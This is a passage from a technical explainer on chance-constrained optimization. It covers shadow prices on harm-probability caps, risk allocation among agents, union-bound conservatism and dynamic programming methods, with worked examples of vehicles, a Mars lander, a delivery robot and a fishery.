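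Without the cap, the best choice would be u = 1. This is 30 standard deviations above the mean strength, so the cable would almost certainly break. Reward rises with u all the way up to 1, so the best permitted choice is the largest u that meets the cap, the point where F(u) = 0.3. On a normal distribution, that point lies 0.5244 standard deviations below the mean:

u = −2 − 0.5244 × 0.1 = −2.05244.

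The Lagrangian for minimizing cost is ½(u − 1)² + λ(F(u) − 0.3). Setting its derivative with respect to u to zero gives

u − 1 + λf(u) = 0, or λ = (1 − u)/f(u).

Here f(u) is the density of ξ at u, the rate at which the harm probability rises as u increases. Write φ for the standard normal density, the height of the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then f(u) = φ(0.5244)/0.1 = 3.477, and

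λ = 3.05244/3.477 = 0.8779.

The shadow price of 0.8779 can be checked by solving the problem again with a slightly looser cap. If the required reliability drops from 0.70 to 0.69, the cap rises from 30% to 31% and the best u moves to −2.04959. The cost falls from 4.6587 to 4.6500, a decrease of 0.0087. The decrease predicted from the shadow price is 0.8779 × 0.01, or about 0.0088. The actual decrease is slightly smaller because the shadow price falls as the cap loosens, reaching 0.864 at 31%.

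In this problem, the price is a poor guide to the effect of large changes in the cap. Removing the cap lets u rise to 1 and eliminates the entire cost of 4.66, but multiplying the price, 0.8779, by the remaining 0.7 of probability gives an estimated saving of only 0.61. The global bound, which would rule out a saving of 4.66, does not apply because this version of the problem has a duality gap. The price falls until the cap reaches about 51%, then rises because ξ is seldom far above its mean, so further increases in u add less and less harm probability.

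Andrieu and colleagues note that for normal distributions, taking the logarithm of the reliability makes the constraint convex. Zhang and Lisser (2026), in *Eventual convexity for separable chance constraints with skewed generalized hyperbolic random variables*, use the logarithmic form for a broad family of skewed distributions and prove that the set of permitted plans is convex once the required reliability is high enough. The multiplier on a logarithmic constraint, here called μ, is a price per unit of log reliability. A small change in the reliability p changes ln p by 1/p times as much, so the price per unit of probability is μ/p. In the example, μ is 0.6145 and p is 0.7, which gives 0.8779 again. Anyone interpreting a multiplier from an optimization program therefore has to know which form of the constraint the program used.

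### Marginal reward divided by marginal harm

The calculation for the cable works for any plan with one adjustable setting x, as long as the cap binds and the harm probability changes with x:

λ = J′(x)/P′(x).

The shadow price is marginal reward divided by marginal harm probability, so it is high when a further step adds a lot of reward or very little harm probability. In the cable problem, reducing the standard deviation of the strength tenfold, to 0.01, makes the density at the cap about ten times higher and lowers the price from 0.878 to 0.086. The system can then go almost up to the mean strength within its allowance, but each further step uses up the allowance ten times faster.

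The denominator depends only on borderline outcomes. Suppose harm occurs when a quantity such as pressure exceeds a threshold. A tiny change in a setting can turn a safe outcome into a harmful one only if the pressure was already at the threshold. Andrieu and colleagues show that the marginal harm probability is the density of the pressure at the threshold, multiplied by the setting's average effect on the pressure in outcomes at the threshold. The setting's effect on pressure well below or well above the threshold does not enter the shadow price.

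Banks and investment firms face a closely related limit, called *value-at-risk*, which requires the firm's value to stay above some floor except with a small probability. This is a cap on the probability of harm, where the harm is the firm falling below the floor. Eisenberg (2007), in *The marginal price of risk with a VaR constraint*, works out what one more contract is worth to a manager who maximizes the firm's expected value under such a limit. The marginal price is either the contract's expected payoff or its expected payoff given that the firm's value is exactly at the floor. The second expression uses the same borderline outcomes as the formula above. Eisenberg's price reflects all of a contract's risk, while in standard asset-pricing models only the part that moves with the whole market affects the price.

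A shadow price on the probability of harm can encourage gambling. Eisenberg (2009), in *Destabilizing properties of a VaR or probability-of-ruin constraint when variances may be infinite*, finds that a firm that is doing poorly may pay a premium for a lottery that makes its portfolio riskier, and that the opposite holds when it is doing well. Compliance with the cap depends only on how likely the firm is to end below the floor. A firm that is likely to end there anyway can lower its probability of ruin by gambling, even if losing would make the ruin much worse. Eisenberg concludes that regulation through such limits can destabilize the financial system.

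### Why strict caps have high prices

Consider a vehicle that drives along a cliff and keeps a safety margin m from the edge. Each unit of margin costs one unit of reward, because the best route runs right beside the edge. The vehicle's position has a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and harm occurs if the error towards the edge exceeds m. Let z = m/σ be the margin in standard deviations. If the vehicle gives up a small amount of margin, its reward rises by that amount and its harm probability rises by φ(z)/σ times that amount. Hence

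λ = 1 ÷ (φ(z)/σ) = σ/φ(z).

The best margin is the smallest one that meets the cap, so the cap determines z. The table shows the price at three caps and λδ, the value of the whole allowance at the current price.

| Cap δ | Margin | Price λ | λδ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33σ | 37.5σ | 0.375σ |
| 0.1% | 3.09σ | 297σ | 0.297σ |
| 0.01% | 3.72σ | 2,526σ | 0.253σ |

Tightening the cap from 1% to 0.01% makes the shadow price λ 67 times higher but reduces the vehicle's reward by only 1.39σ. The shadow price is the reward gained from a small step towards the edge, divided by the harm probability the step adds. At 3.72 standard deviations, the bell curve is so low that the step adds very little probability, which makes the shadow price high. The product λδ falls slightly.

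By the global bound, doubling the cap gains at most λδ. Suppose that σ is 10 centimetres and that each centimetre of margin costs £1. At a cap of 0.01%, the price is about £25,000 per unit of probability, but doubling the cap to 0.02% gains only £1.79, within the λδ limit of £2.53. Raising the cap to 1% gains £13.90, far less than the £250 found by multiplying the price by the change in the cap. The price holds only for small changes, and this change is about a hundred times the original cap. Doubling a strict cap, or even loosening it a hundredfold, therefore gains very little reward, however high the price. Lowering the cap to zero, by contrast, would require an infinite margin, because a normal error has no upper limit.

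Deo and Murthy (2025), in *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization*, ask how much capacity an electricity distributor would have to add to halve its probability of falling seriously short of demand, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. For the vehicle, the same halving of the cap takes 0.20σ of extra margin. Multiplying the shadow price at 1 in 1,000, 297σ, by the reduction of 0.0005 gives a lower bound of 0.15σ. Deo and Murthy show for a wide class of problems how the minimum cost grows as the permitted failure probability approaches zero. The rate depends mainly on how often each uncertain quantity takes extreme values, not on how the quantities vary together.

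Suppose instead that the vehicle's error exceeds a margin m with probability 1/m², for margins of at least 1. This distribution has a *heavy tail*, meaning that very large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. The margins at the three caps are then 10, 31.6 and 100. The price is m³/2, which gives 500, about 15,800 and 500,000. The product λδ is m/2, so it rises from 5 to 15.8 to 50 as the cap tightens. Under these errors, a strict cap has a high price and a lot of reward is also at stake. Halving the cap from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 increases the margin by 41%, compared with about 6% under normal errors.

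## How an optimizer divides one risk allowance among its uses

Most plans can use their risk allowance in more than one place. Ono and Williams describe risk as a resource that a system can use to improve its performance. Their example is a racing driver who wants to finish as fast as possible while keeping the probability of a crash below 0.01%. A good driver stays in the middle of the track on the straight and passes close to the wall only at the corner, where this shortens the route. The same small probability of a crash saves more time at the corner, so the driver should use most of the 0.01% there.

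In general, an optimal plan takes each risk up to the point where a little more harm probability would add λ units of reward per unit of probability, with the same λ for every risk.

### Splitting one cap into many

To plan the driver's route, one needs the probability that the car hits the wall at any moment of the race. This is hard to compute, because the car's position at one moment depends on its position just before. The *union bound*, or Boole's inequality, avoids the problem. For any harmful events A₁ to Aₙ,

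P(A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(Aₙ).

If each event i has a probability of at most Δᵢ, and the shares Δᵢ add up to no more than δ, the probability that any harm occurs is at most δ. This replaces one cap on a complicated event with a separate cap on each simple event. If errors are normally distributed, each of these caps amounts to a safety margin, which widens as the share shrinks.

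Earlier planners fixed the shares of the risk allowance in advance, usually making them equal. In *Iterative Risk Allocation*, Ono and Williams (2008) let the planner choose the split. Their algorithm starts with equal shares and computes the best actions. It then takes back part of any share the plan doesn't fully use, divides it among the places where the plan has reached its limit, and recomputes the actions. The cost never rises from one round to the next. Ono and Williams also prove that choosing the split is a convex problem if the cost is convex and the cap is at most 50%, but their algorithm doesn't always find the best split.

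The optimizer was tested on 237 randomly generated problems, each with a 5% cap on the probability of leaving a corridor during ten time steps. Its average objective value was 0.091 (lower is better), compared with 0.350 for an older method that keeps an entire ellipsoid of likely positions inside the corridor. A method based on random samples averaged 0.096 but took 212 seconds per problem, compared with 0.33 seconds for the optimizer.

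The best split can be very uneven. In *Robust, Goal-directed Plan Execution with Bounded Risk*, Ono (2012) planned a path with a 1% cap and 42 limits on the vehicle's position. Only five of the limits received more than a negligible share of the allowance, all at the same boundary during the first five time steps. An equal split would have assigned most of the allowance to limits where it was of no use.

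Control engineers still use this approach. Barbosa and Löfberg (2026), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, split the cap with the union bound and note that fixed shares often make a plan too cautious. Their planner also chooses a rule for how strongly the vehicle corrects its errors. Optimizing that rule and the split together is a nonconvex problem, so the planner picks the rule from a list prepared in advance.

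### The equal-price rule

Let Vᵢ(Δᵢ) be the highest reward that use i can bring with a share Δᵢ, and suppose that the rewards add up. Moving a tiny amount ε of the allowance from use j to use i changes the total reward by about

ε[Vᵢ′(Δᵢ) − Vⱼ′(Δⱼ)].

If the two slopes differ, moving some allowance towards the steeper one raises the total. At the best split, therefore,

Vᵢ′(Δᵢ) = λ for every use that receives a share, and
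Vᵢ′(0) ≤ λ for every use that receives none.

This common slope is also the shadow price of the whole cap, because a little extra allowance adds the same reward wherever the planner uses it.

Suppose two agents share an allowance of 0.1%. The first gains 2√Δ₁ from its share Δ₁, and the second gains √Δ₂ from its share Δ₂. Their marginal gains are 1/√Δ₁ and 1/(2√Δ₂), which are equal when Δ₁ = 4Δ₂. The first agent should therefore get 0.08% and the second 0.02%.

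| Share of agent 1 | Share of agent 2 | Marginal gain, agent 1 | Marginal gain, agent 2 | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.05% | 44.7 | 22.4 | 0.0671 |
| 0.08% | 0.02% | 35.4 | 35.4 | 0.0707 |
| 0.09% | 0.01% | 33.3 | 50.0 | 0.0700 |

With equal shares, a small increase in allowance is worth twice as much to the first agent as to the second. The best split raises the total gain by about 5% over equal shares. The agents' joint frontier is V(δ) = √(5δ), and its slope at δ = 0.1% equals the common price, 35.4.

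The rule gives the best split only if each use has diminishing returns. If both agents gained Δ² from a share Δ, equal shares would equalize their marginal gains but give the lowest possible total, and giving everything to one agent would be best. *Designing Independent Variation* (2026) applies the rule to a firm that experiments with its prices, where the budget is the revenue the firm is willing to put at risk and the return is information. The ratio of marginal information to marginal risk should be the same for every experiment the firm runs. But the paper uses this only as a benchmark, because the costs it later considers are not convex.

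Equal shares can be right for a different objective. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) divides an error budget among the steps of an AI pipeline and proves that equal shares maximize a guaranteed lower bound on the probability that no step fails. With a 10% budget and two steps, equal shares guarantee a probability of at least 90.25% (0.95 × 0.95), while shares of 8% and 2% guarantee at least 90.16%. The proof leaves out how much reward each step could gain from a larger share, and the paper notes that a harder step may need more of the budget in practice.

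### A market for risk

When several agents work on one mission, the loss of any of them may count as failure. By the union bound, the mission meets its cap if the agents' shares add up to at most δ. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions then give all agents the same price of risk, λ, and complementary slackness becomes

λ(δ − ΣΔᵢ) = 0.

The condition Vᵢ′(Δᵢ) = λ is also what an agent would satisfy if it ignored all the others and maximized Vᵢ(Δᵢ) − λΔᵢ, its own reward minus a payment for the risk it takes. Each agent can therefore plan separately once it knows the price. Ono and Williams (2009), in *Market-based Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems*, turned this into an algorithm, Market-based Iterative Risk Allocation (MIRA):

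1. A central program sends every agent an initial price.
2. Each agent works out its best plan at that price and reports its *demand*, the amount of risk the plan takes.
3. If total demand equals the supply, δ, the program stops. Otherwise it raises the price when demand is too high and lowers it when demand is too low.
4. The agents plan again at the new price.

In the example with two agents, the agents demand 1/λ² and 1/(4λ²) at price λ. At a price of 30, their demands add up to 0.139%, more than the 0.1% available. At 40, they add up to 0.078%. Demand equals supply at 35.4, where the agents choose 0.08% and 0.02% without knowing each other's gains.

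Economists call this kind of price adjustment *tâtonnement*. In the textbook version, the price changes in proportion to the excess demand. This converges only if the steps are small enough, and the safe step size is hard to know in advance. Ono and Williams instead use Brent's method, a standard way to find where a function crosses zero. It combines repeated halving of an interval with faster interpolation steps, and it doesn't require the slope of the demand curve.

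The method converges if total demand is a continuous function of the price. Ono proves that demand is continuous and never rises with the price for agents with linear dynamics, normally distributed errors, convex costs and limits, and a cap below 50%. Continuity can fail when plans are indivisible. If a system must pick plan A, B or C outright, its demand is 4% at prices just below 133.3 and 1% at prices just above, so its demand is not 2% at any price.

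Before searching for a price, the algorithm checks two special cases. If the agents' total demand at a price of zero is within the supply, the cap is slack and the price stays at zero. If even the safest plans add up to more risk than the supply, no plan meets the cap under this way of counting. A mission with several caps needs a price for each, but Brent's method can search for only one. Other methods can find several prices at once, though Ono notes that they generally need stronger conditions to converge.

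Ono and Williams tested the algorithm on the two firefighting aircraft with a shared 0.1% cap. It minimized the weighted sum of the aircraft's expected altitudes over the fire, with the water tanker's altitude weighted 100 times as heavily as the reconnaissance aircraft's. The tanker received 99.2% of the risk allowance and the reconnaissance aircraft 0.8%. The weighted sum was within 0.01% of what a central planner achieved.

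The shares are about what the equal-price rule predicts. As with the vehicle on the cliff, the price is inversely proportional to φ(z), but here it is also proportional to the weight on the aircraft's altitude. That weight is 100 times higher for the tanker, so equal prices require its φ(z) to be 100 times higher too. The probability of an error beyond a wide margin is roughly φ(z)/z, and the tanker's z is smaller, so its share should be somewhat more than 100 times the other aircraft's. The actual ratio was 124.

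They also measured computing time on ten problems with randomly generated constraints for each team size:

| Agents | Central planner | Market, proportional price steps | Market, Brent's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.9 s | 80.6 s | 6.4 s |
| 4 | 63.8 s | 540.5 s | 18.1 s |
| 8 | 318.5 s | 797.8 s | 37.5 s |

Ono later ran 100 problems for each of several team sizes from 2 to 128 agents. This time the market was slower than the central planner for teams of fewer than eight and faster for larger ones, though Ono required a more exact solution from the market. The search took about 40 price adjustments regardless of team size, and the central program used at most 0.1% of the computing time. Larger teams still took longer because every round waits for the slowest agent. The figures assume that agents compute in parallel and exchange messages without delay, so a real team with slow communication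 would gain less.

### Ranking many small risks

Often a system has to make many separate yes-or-no choices instead of adjusting a few shares. Suppose the delivery robot can take any of four shortcuts on its round, its reward is the time saved, and the cap on the probability of a collision is 0.1%.

| Shortcut | Minutes saved | Added collision probability | Minutes per 0.01 percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
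| Footpath | 10 | 0.02% | 5 |
| Car park | 20 | 0.05% | 4 |
| Level crossing | 12 | 0.06% | 2 |
| Main road | 30 | 0.30% | 1 |

Let rᵢ be the reward of shortcut i, qᵢ its collision probability and xᵢ the chance that the robot takes it. If the collisions are independent and unlikely, their probabilities nearly add up, so the Lagrangian is

Σxᵢ(rᵢ − λqᵢ) + λδ.

Each shortcut has its own term, so the robot should take every shortcut with rᵢ/qᵢ above λ and none with rᵢ/qᵢ below λ. The footpath and the car park use 0.07%. The remaining 0.03% is enough to take the level crossing half of the time, which brings the total to 36 minutes. The level crossing is the shortcut at the cutoff, so the price equals its ratio, 2 minutes per 0.01 percentage point. The main road saves the most time, but its ratio is below the cutoff. It becomes worth using only when the cap exceeds 0.13%, and the price then drops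 to 1 minute per 0.01 percentage point.

At this price, the robot's choice maximizes the Lagrangian, and its reward equals that maximum because it uses the whole allowance. No other choice that meets the cap can have a higher reward, by the Lagrangian bound from the first section.

The same argument, with detection in place of reward and false rejection in place of harm, gives the *Neyman–Pearson lemma*, the central result on the hypothesis tests described earlier. Rejecting the first explanation after result i raises the probability of detecting the second by f₁(i), the probability of that result if the second explanation is true. It also raises the probability of a false rejection by f₀(i), the probability of that result if the first explanation is true. The best test therefore rejects when the *likelihood ratio* f₁(i)/f₀(i) is above a cutoff and decides at random when the ratio equals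 the cutoff.

In the earlier example with five coin tosses, the likelihood ratio is 7.59 after five heads, 2.53 after four and 0.84 after three. The best test under the 5% cap makes its random draw after four heads, so the shadow price is 2.53. Raising the cap from 5% to 6% would increase the probability of detecting the biased coin by 2.53 percentage points.

If the robot is not allowed to randomize, ranking shortcuts by ratio can miss the best combination. Under a 0.11% cap, the two shortcuts with the best ratios save 30 minutes, and adding a third would exceed the cap. The car park and the level crossing together save 32 minutes and use exactly 0.11%.

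### What the union bound wastes

For two harmful events, the sum of their probabilities counts outcomes in which both occur twice. The excess is

P(A) + P(B) − P(A or B) = P(A and B).

The bound is exact if no two of the events can happen together. If n events always occur together and have equal shares of the allowance δ, the real probability of harm is only δ/n. If the events are independent and the cap is strict, very little of the allowance goes unused. Under a 1% cap, the real probability is then at least 0.995%, however many events share the allowance.

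Ono argues that most practical problems are closer to the exact case than to the worst one, since hitting one obstacle seldom implies hitting another. The measurements mostly support this. In a path-planning problem with caps of 10%, 0.1% and 0.001%, simulated failure rates were 9.53%, 0.0964% and 0.00095%. In 20 random control problems with a binding 1% cap, the average failure rate was 0.79%, a larger gap than independent failures could explain. In the 237 corridor problems, the average was 3.78% under a 5% cap, although some of that gap may come from suboptimal splits of the allowance.

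The union bound is less accurate when it covers the same danger at many moments. A robot that is too close to a wall now will probably still be too close a tenth of a second later, and the union bound adds the full collision probability at both moments. Patil and Tanaka (2021), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation*, compared several bounds with detailed simulations of 100 robot paths. The union bound was off by an average of 40.6 percentage points. Hunter's bound, which subtracts the probability that certain pairs of events both occur, was off by 8.6. A version that takes less computation and subtracts only the overlap between consecutive moments was off by 10.3. The average collision probability on these paths was above 40%, so the errors would be much smaller in percentage points under a strict cap. But more computing power doesn't solve the problem,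 because the union bound quickly rose to 1 as Patil and Tanaka divided the same path into finer time steps.

A planner that relies on the bound can lose reward in two ways. Schmid and colleagues found that such a planner overestimates the harm probability of the policy it chooses, and that this policy performs worse than the best policy with the same real harm probability. The second loss remains even if someone measures the real harm probability and loosens the nominal cap to compensate.

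Different splits also waste different amounts of the risk allowance. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) gave three versions of a controller the same total allowance. The controller's objective was to raise an output as far as possible without crossing a limit.

| Share of the budget over time | Average final output | Average probability of crossing the limit |
|---|---|---|
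| Rising | 0.419 | 1.74% |
| Equal | 0.400 | 1.23% |
| Falling | 0.292 | 0.25% |

The split with the highest output also had the highest real risk, so better use of the same risk can't explain all of its advantage.

Complementary slackness applies here to the sum of the shares, not to the real probability of harm. A planner can use up its nominal allowance, with a positive multiplier, while the real probability of harm is still below the cap. The multiplier is then the shadow price of the nominal allowance. For example, if a planner counts a single harm event twice and gives each copy half of δ, its reward is V(δ/2). Its multiplier is therefore V′(δ/2)/2, which is half the marginal reward per unit of real harm probability at that point.

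## Computing the price when decisions unfold over time

A controller that acts over many steps can react to what happens along the way. For example, a robot that slips towards a ledge can steer away from it. Harm usually means leaving a set of safe states at any time during the run. Even with only 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, there are 4²⁰⁰ ways to assign an action to every state at every step, which is far too many policies to compare one by one. Most of the methods below therefore start with a trial price λ, find the policy that maximizes J − λP, compare its harm probability with the cap, and adjust the price.

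### Dynamic programming with a multiplier

For a fixed λ, *dynamic programming* can find the best policy by working backwards. It finds the best action in every state at the last step, which gives the value of each of those states. It then uses these values to find the best action in every state one step earlier, and continues back to the start. With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, it evaluates only 800 combinations of state, action and step.

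White's *Dynamic Programming and Probabilistic Constraints* (1974) combined this method with Lagrange multipliers for systems with limits on the probability of entering certain states. Each multiplier gives a policy that is optimal when the cap equals that policy's own harm probability, but the caps covered this way may have gaps between them. In the three-plan example, no price selects a single plan with a harm probability of 2%. White showed that mixed policies fill the gaps, and that one can often calculate the unmixed policies first and build the mixtures from them.

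Dynamic programming needs a total that is a sum of terms, each depending only on the current state and action. A penalty for *ever* leaving the safe set doesn't fit this form, because the vehicle's position at the last step isn't enough to determine whether it left the set earlier. Limiting the risk at each step separately would be easier, but small risks add up over a run, as in the earlier example of the AI agent's monitor.

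In *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, Wang and Gros (2022) make dynamic programming work again by adding a function to the state as an extra variable. Their solution is exact, but they acknowledge that it makes the problem much harder to compute.

### A charge for every unsafe step

Before each Mars Exploration Rover entered the atmosphere, NASA's ground operators decided whether to correct its course by checking whether the probability of a safe landing was above 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity. These thresholds capped the probability of a failed landing at 9% and 4%. *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) presents a method that could let spacecraft manage such limits themselves.

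One method applies a penalty of λ for every step that the system spends in an unsafe state. The expected number of unsafe steps is a sum over steps, so dynamic programming applies. By the union bound, this expected number is at least as large as the probability of any unsafe step, so a policy that keeps the expected number below δ meets the cap.

The expected number of unsafe steps never rises as λ increases, so Ono and colleagues can search for the price with Brent's method, as in the market for risk. The program keeps one price that is too low and one that is high enough, narrows the interval between them, and returns the policy for the higher price. This policy always meets the cap. By the Lagrangian bound, its reward falls short of the optimum by at most λ times the unused allowance.

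The method was tested on a simulated Mars landing with real terrain data. The lander could correct its aim by up to 3,000 metres during entry, 20 metres during powered descent and 6 metres while avoiding hazards, and each correction had a random error. The method sought to minimise the distance the rover would have to drive to visit its scientific targets. The map had four million possible positions at each step.

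| Cap δ | Price λ (metres per unit of probability) | Expected drive | Computed risk | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 725.2 | 637.81 m | 0.990% | 0.07 m |
| 0.1% | 801.0 | 644.82 m | 0.0160% | 0.67 m |
| 0.01% | 910.5 | 645.54 m | 0.0094% | 0.005 m |

Under the 0.1% cap, the lander leaves 84% of its allowance unused, even though the price is positive. At prices just below 800, the best aim point is near a scientific target labelled D. At prices just above 800, it is near target E, which has fewer obstacles around it. The risk jumps from above 0.1% to far below it, and no price gives a value in between. White filled this kind of gap with mixed policies, but Ono and colleagues return a single policy. A lander that chose at random between the two aim points could use the whole allowance, but by the bound in the last column, this would shorten the expected drive by at most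 67 centimetres.

In 40 runs with randomly placed targets, the search took an average of 16 rounds and about three minutes on an ordinary computer of the time.

### Recording whether harm has occurred

If a vehicle enters an unsafe area and stays there for ten steps, the method above penalizes it ten times for one breach. Schmid and colleagues apply the penalty λ only once by adding a bit b to the state. The bit is 1 as long as the system has stayed safe and changes permanently to 0 at the first breach. The penalty λ(1 − b) then depends only on the final state, and the average of 1 − b at the end of the run is exactly the harm probability P, so no union bound is needed.

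Let x be the state, u the action and r the reward at each step. Let W(x, b) be the highest expected total from that point on, including the penalty. In terms of reward, the recursion is:

W_N(x, b) = r_N(x) − λ(1 − b) at the end, and

W_k(x, b) = max over u of { r_k(x, u) + E[W_{k+1}(x′, b′)] } at every earlier step k,

where x′ and b′ are the state and the bit at the next step. Schmid and colleagues prove that a policy without any randomization attains the maximum for each fixed λ. They assume that the set of actions is closed and bounded and that costs and transition probabilities change continuously with the action.

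Suppose the delivery robot has to cross two roads. A fast crossing earns a reward of 10 and has a 5% probability of a collision, while a slow one earns 4 and has a 1% probability. Harm means at least one collision. With λ at 155, the calculation is:

1. At the second road, if there has been no collision, crossing slowly is worth 4 − 0.01 × 155 = 2.45 and crossing fast is worth 10 − 0.05 × 155 = 2.25. The robot should cross slowly.
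2. If there has already been a collision, the penalty is due whatever the robot does. It should cross fast, for a total of 10 − 155 = −145.
3. At the first road, crossing slowly is worth 4 + 0.99 × 2.45 − 0.01 × 145 = 4.98. Crossing fast is worth 10 + 0.95 × 2.45 − 0.05 × 145 = 5.08. The robot should cross fast.

The best policies for different prices come from this list:

| First road | Second road, no collision yet | Second road, after a collision | Reward J | Harm probability P |
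|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | slow | fast | 8.06 | 1.99% |
| slow | fast | fast | 14.00 | 5.95% |
| fast | slow | fast | 14.30 | 5.95% |
| fast | fast | fast | 20.00 | 9.75% |

The two middle policies have the same harm probability, but taking the larger risk first earns 0.3 more. If the robot collides at the first road, it no longer has to be careful at the second.

### Finding the price by bisection

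A higher price never makes the best policy more dangerous. Let π be a best policy at price λ and π′ a best policy at a higher price λ′. Then

J(π) − λP(π) ≥ J(π′) − λP(π′) and J(π′) − λ′P(π′) ≥ J(π) − λ′P(π).

Adding the two inequalities gives (λ′ − λ)[P(π) − P(π′)] ≥ 0, so P(π′) ≤ P(π). If the best policy at some price breaks the cap, the right price is at least that high, and if it meets the cap, the right price is at most that high. *Bisection* can therefore find the right price by repeatedly testing the middle of an interval and keeping the half that contains the answer.

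The interval starts at zero. For its upper end, Schmid and colleagues use a bound that they credit to Pfeiffer (2015). In terms of reward, it is

λ_max = (J_max − J_safe)/(δ − P_min),

where J_max is the highest reward without a cap, P_min is the lowest attainable harm probability, and J_safe is the reward of a policy that attains P_min. The numerator is the range of rewards, or of costs in their version, and the denominator is the attainable safety minus the required safety. A policy with P above δ gains at most J_max − J_safe over the safest policy and adds more than δ − P_min of harm probability. At the price λ_max, the extra penalty exceeds the gain, so the best policy must meet the cap.

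Under a 5% cap, the robot's upper bound is (20 − 8.06)/(0.05 − 0.0199), or 396.7. The search then goes as follows:

| Round | Price tested | Harm probability of the best policy | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198.3 | 1.99% | 0 to 198.3 |
| 2 | 99.2 | 9.75% | 99.2 to 198.3 |
| 3 | 148.8 | 9.75% | 148.8 to 198.3 |
| 4 | 173.5 | 1.99% | 148.8 to 173.5 |
| 5 | 161.2 | 1.99% | 148.8 to 161.2 |
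| 6 | 155.0 | 5.95% | 155.0 to 161.2 |

The program mixes the policies from the two ends of the interval so that their average harm probability is exactly δ. If P₁ is the harm probability at the lower price and P₂ the one at the higher price, it follows the safer policy with probability

p = (P₁ − δ)/(P₁ − P₂).

After six rounds, the robot follows the slow policy with probability 0.24, and otherwise crosses the first road fast and the second slowly unless it has collided. Its expected reward is 12.80, the optimum. The exact shadow price is the slope between these two policies, (14.30 − 8.06)/(0.0595 − 0.0199), or about 157.6.

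If the search stops early, the loss is still limited. Let λ₁ and λ₂ be the two ends of the interval. Each gives an upper bound on V(δ):

V(δ) ≤ J₁ − λ₁(P₁ − δ) and V(δ) ≤ J₂ + λ₂(δ − P₂).

Averaging these bounds with weights 1 − p and p, and subtracting the reward of the mixed policy, gives

loss ≤ p(1 − p)(λ₂ − λ₁)(P₁ − P₂).

The product p(1 − p) is at most ¼, and two probabilities differ by at most 1. The interval halves in every round, so after M rounds the loss is at most λ_max/4 × (½)ᴹ. After five rounds, for example, the robot would mix the slowest and fastest policies and earn 12.69. Under the first bound, the loss is at most 0.23, and the actual loss is 0.11.

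### Tests on vehicles and a fishery

Schmid and colleagues compared their method with charging for every unsafe step. In one problem, a vehicle moves at constant speed for 20 steps and chooses only its direction, while random disturbances push it around. The cost grows with the square of the vehicle's distance from a central point. Both methods had to keep the probability of the vehicle becoming unsafe to at most 10%.

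With the single charge, λ was 12,645 and the average cost was 7,260. With the charge per step, λ was 8,205 and the average cost was 7,580. The two values of λ can't be compared directly because they have different units. The first is a price per unit of harm probability, or about 126 units of cost per percentage point. The second is a price per expected unsafe step, and one breach can include many unsafe steps. Both vehicles had the same real probability of staying safe, so the difference in average cost comes from their behavior. The vehicle with the per-step charge hurried out of the unsafe area after entering it, even when a route through the area had a lower cost.

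In a second vehicle problem, the unsafe area covered the lowest-cost positions. At a required safety of 60%, the cost was 4,122 with the single charge and 5,822 with the older method. The results at a required safety of 10% show the size of each of the two union-bound losses described earlier. The older method's cost was 4,113. Measuring the real harm probability instead of using the union bound reduced the cost to 3,330, and charging λ once instead of at every step reduced it further, to 1,522. These caps are very loose, and Schmid and colleagues note that the difference between the methods disappears as the required safety approaches 100%, provided that a completely safe policy exists.

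The last test used a model of a fishery. The controller set the fishing effort over 100 time steps and had to keep the fish stock above 13 units throughout with 75% probability. Below that level, the stock almost never recovered, even without fishing. The union bound would have made this requirement seem impossible to meet, so the comparison again used the real probability of safety for both methods. The single charge gave a total catch of 130.13 units, compared with 121.69 for the per-step charge.

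The two controllers also took their risks at different times. With a charge per step, an early collapse of the stock incurs more charges than a late one, because they continue until the end. The controller charged this way fished cautiously at first, then fished hard and deliberately let the stock collapse near the end, when few charges remained. The controller with a single charge fished harder early on, and when a collapse was likely, it tried to catch whatever was left. The delivery robot prefers to take its larger risk at the first road for the same reason.

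### Why the controller stops avoiding danger

After a breach, b is 0 and the penalty λ is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the choice between them, however large it is. The controller therefore follows the policy that would be optimal with no cap. A second breach adds nothing to P, because P is the probability that harm occurs at least once.

The same reasoning affects decisions before a breach. If the system is likely to leave the safe set anyway, staying careful reduces the expected penalty only slightly, and a controller may give up the remaining chance of staying safe for a higher reward. Schmid and colleagues describe their policies as "controversial" for many applications because the controller may break the constraint on purpose. They contrast this with learning agents that pursue short-term rewards early in training but stop doing so once they have learned the optimal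 policy. Here the behaviour is optimal, so better optimization does not remove it.

In their view, this formulation fits a task that restarts from the same state after each run, repeats indefinitely, and has a constraint that no longer matters once the system has broken it. For example, a constraint against burning up no longer matters for a satellite that has already burned up. But a robot that has hit one pedestrian can still hit another, so a designer who wants it to remain careful has to include the second collision in the problem, perhaps as a separate harm event with its own cap.

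Penalizing every unsafe step by λ gives the controller a reason to return to safety, but it can favor the policy that is more likely to cause harm. Schmid and colleagues give a three-step example. One policy has a 10% probability of becoming unsafe at the first step and staying unsafe, for an expected penalty of 0.3λ. The other has a 20% probability of becoming unsafe at the last step, for an expected penalty of 0.2λ. If the policies are otherwise equally good, the method chooses the second for any positive λ, even though it is twice as likely to cause harm.

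### Linear programs that give the exact price

Bisection approaches the right price but may never reach it exactly. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming*, compute it with a linear program when the numbers of states and actions are finite. In terms of reward, the program chooses λ ≥ 0 and a value W for every state, bit and step, so as to minimize W at the start, subject to

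W_N(x, b) ≥ r_N(x) − λ(1 − b) + λδ, and

W_k(x, b) ≥ r_k(x, u) + E[W_{k+1}(x′, b′)] for every action u.

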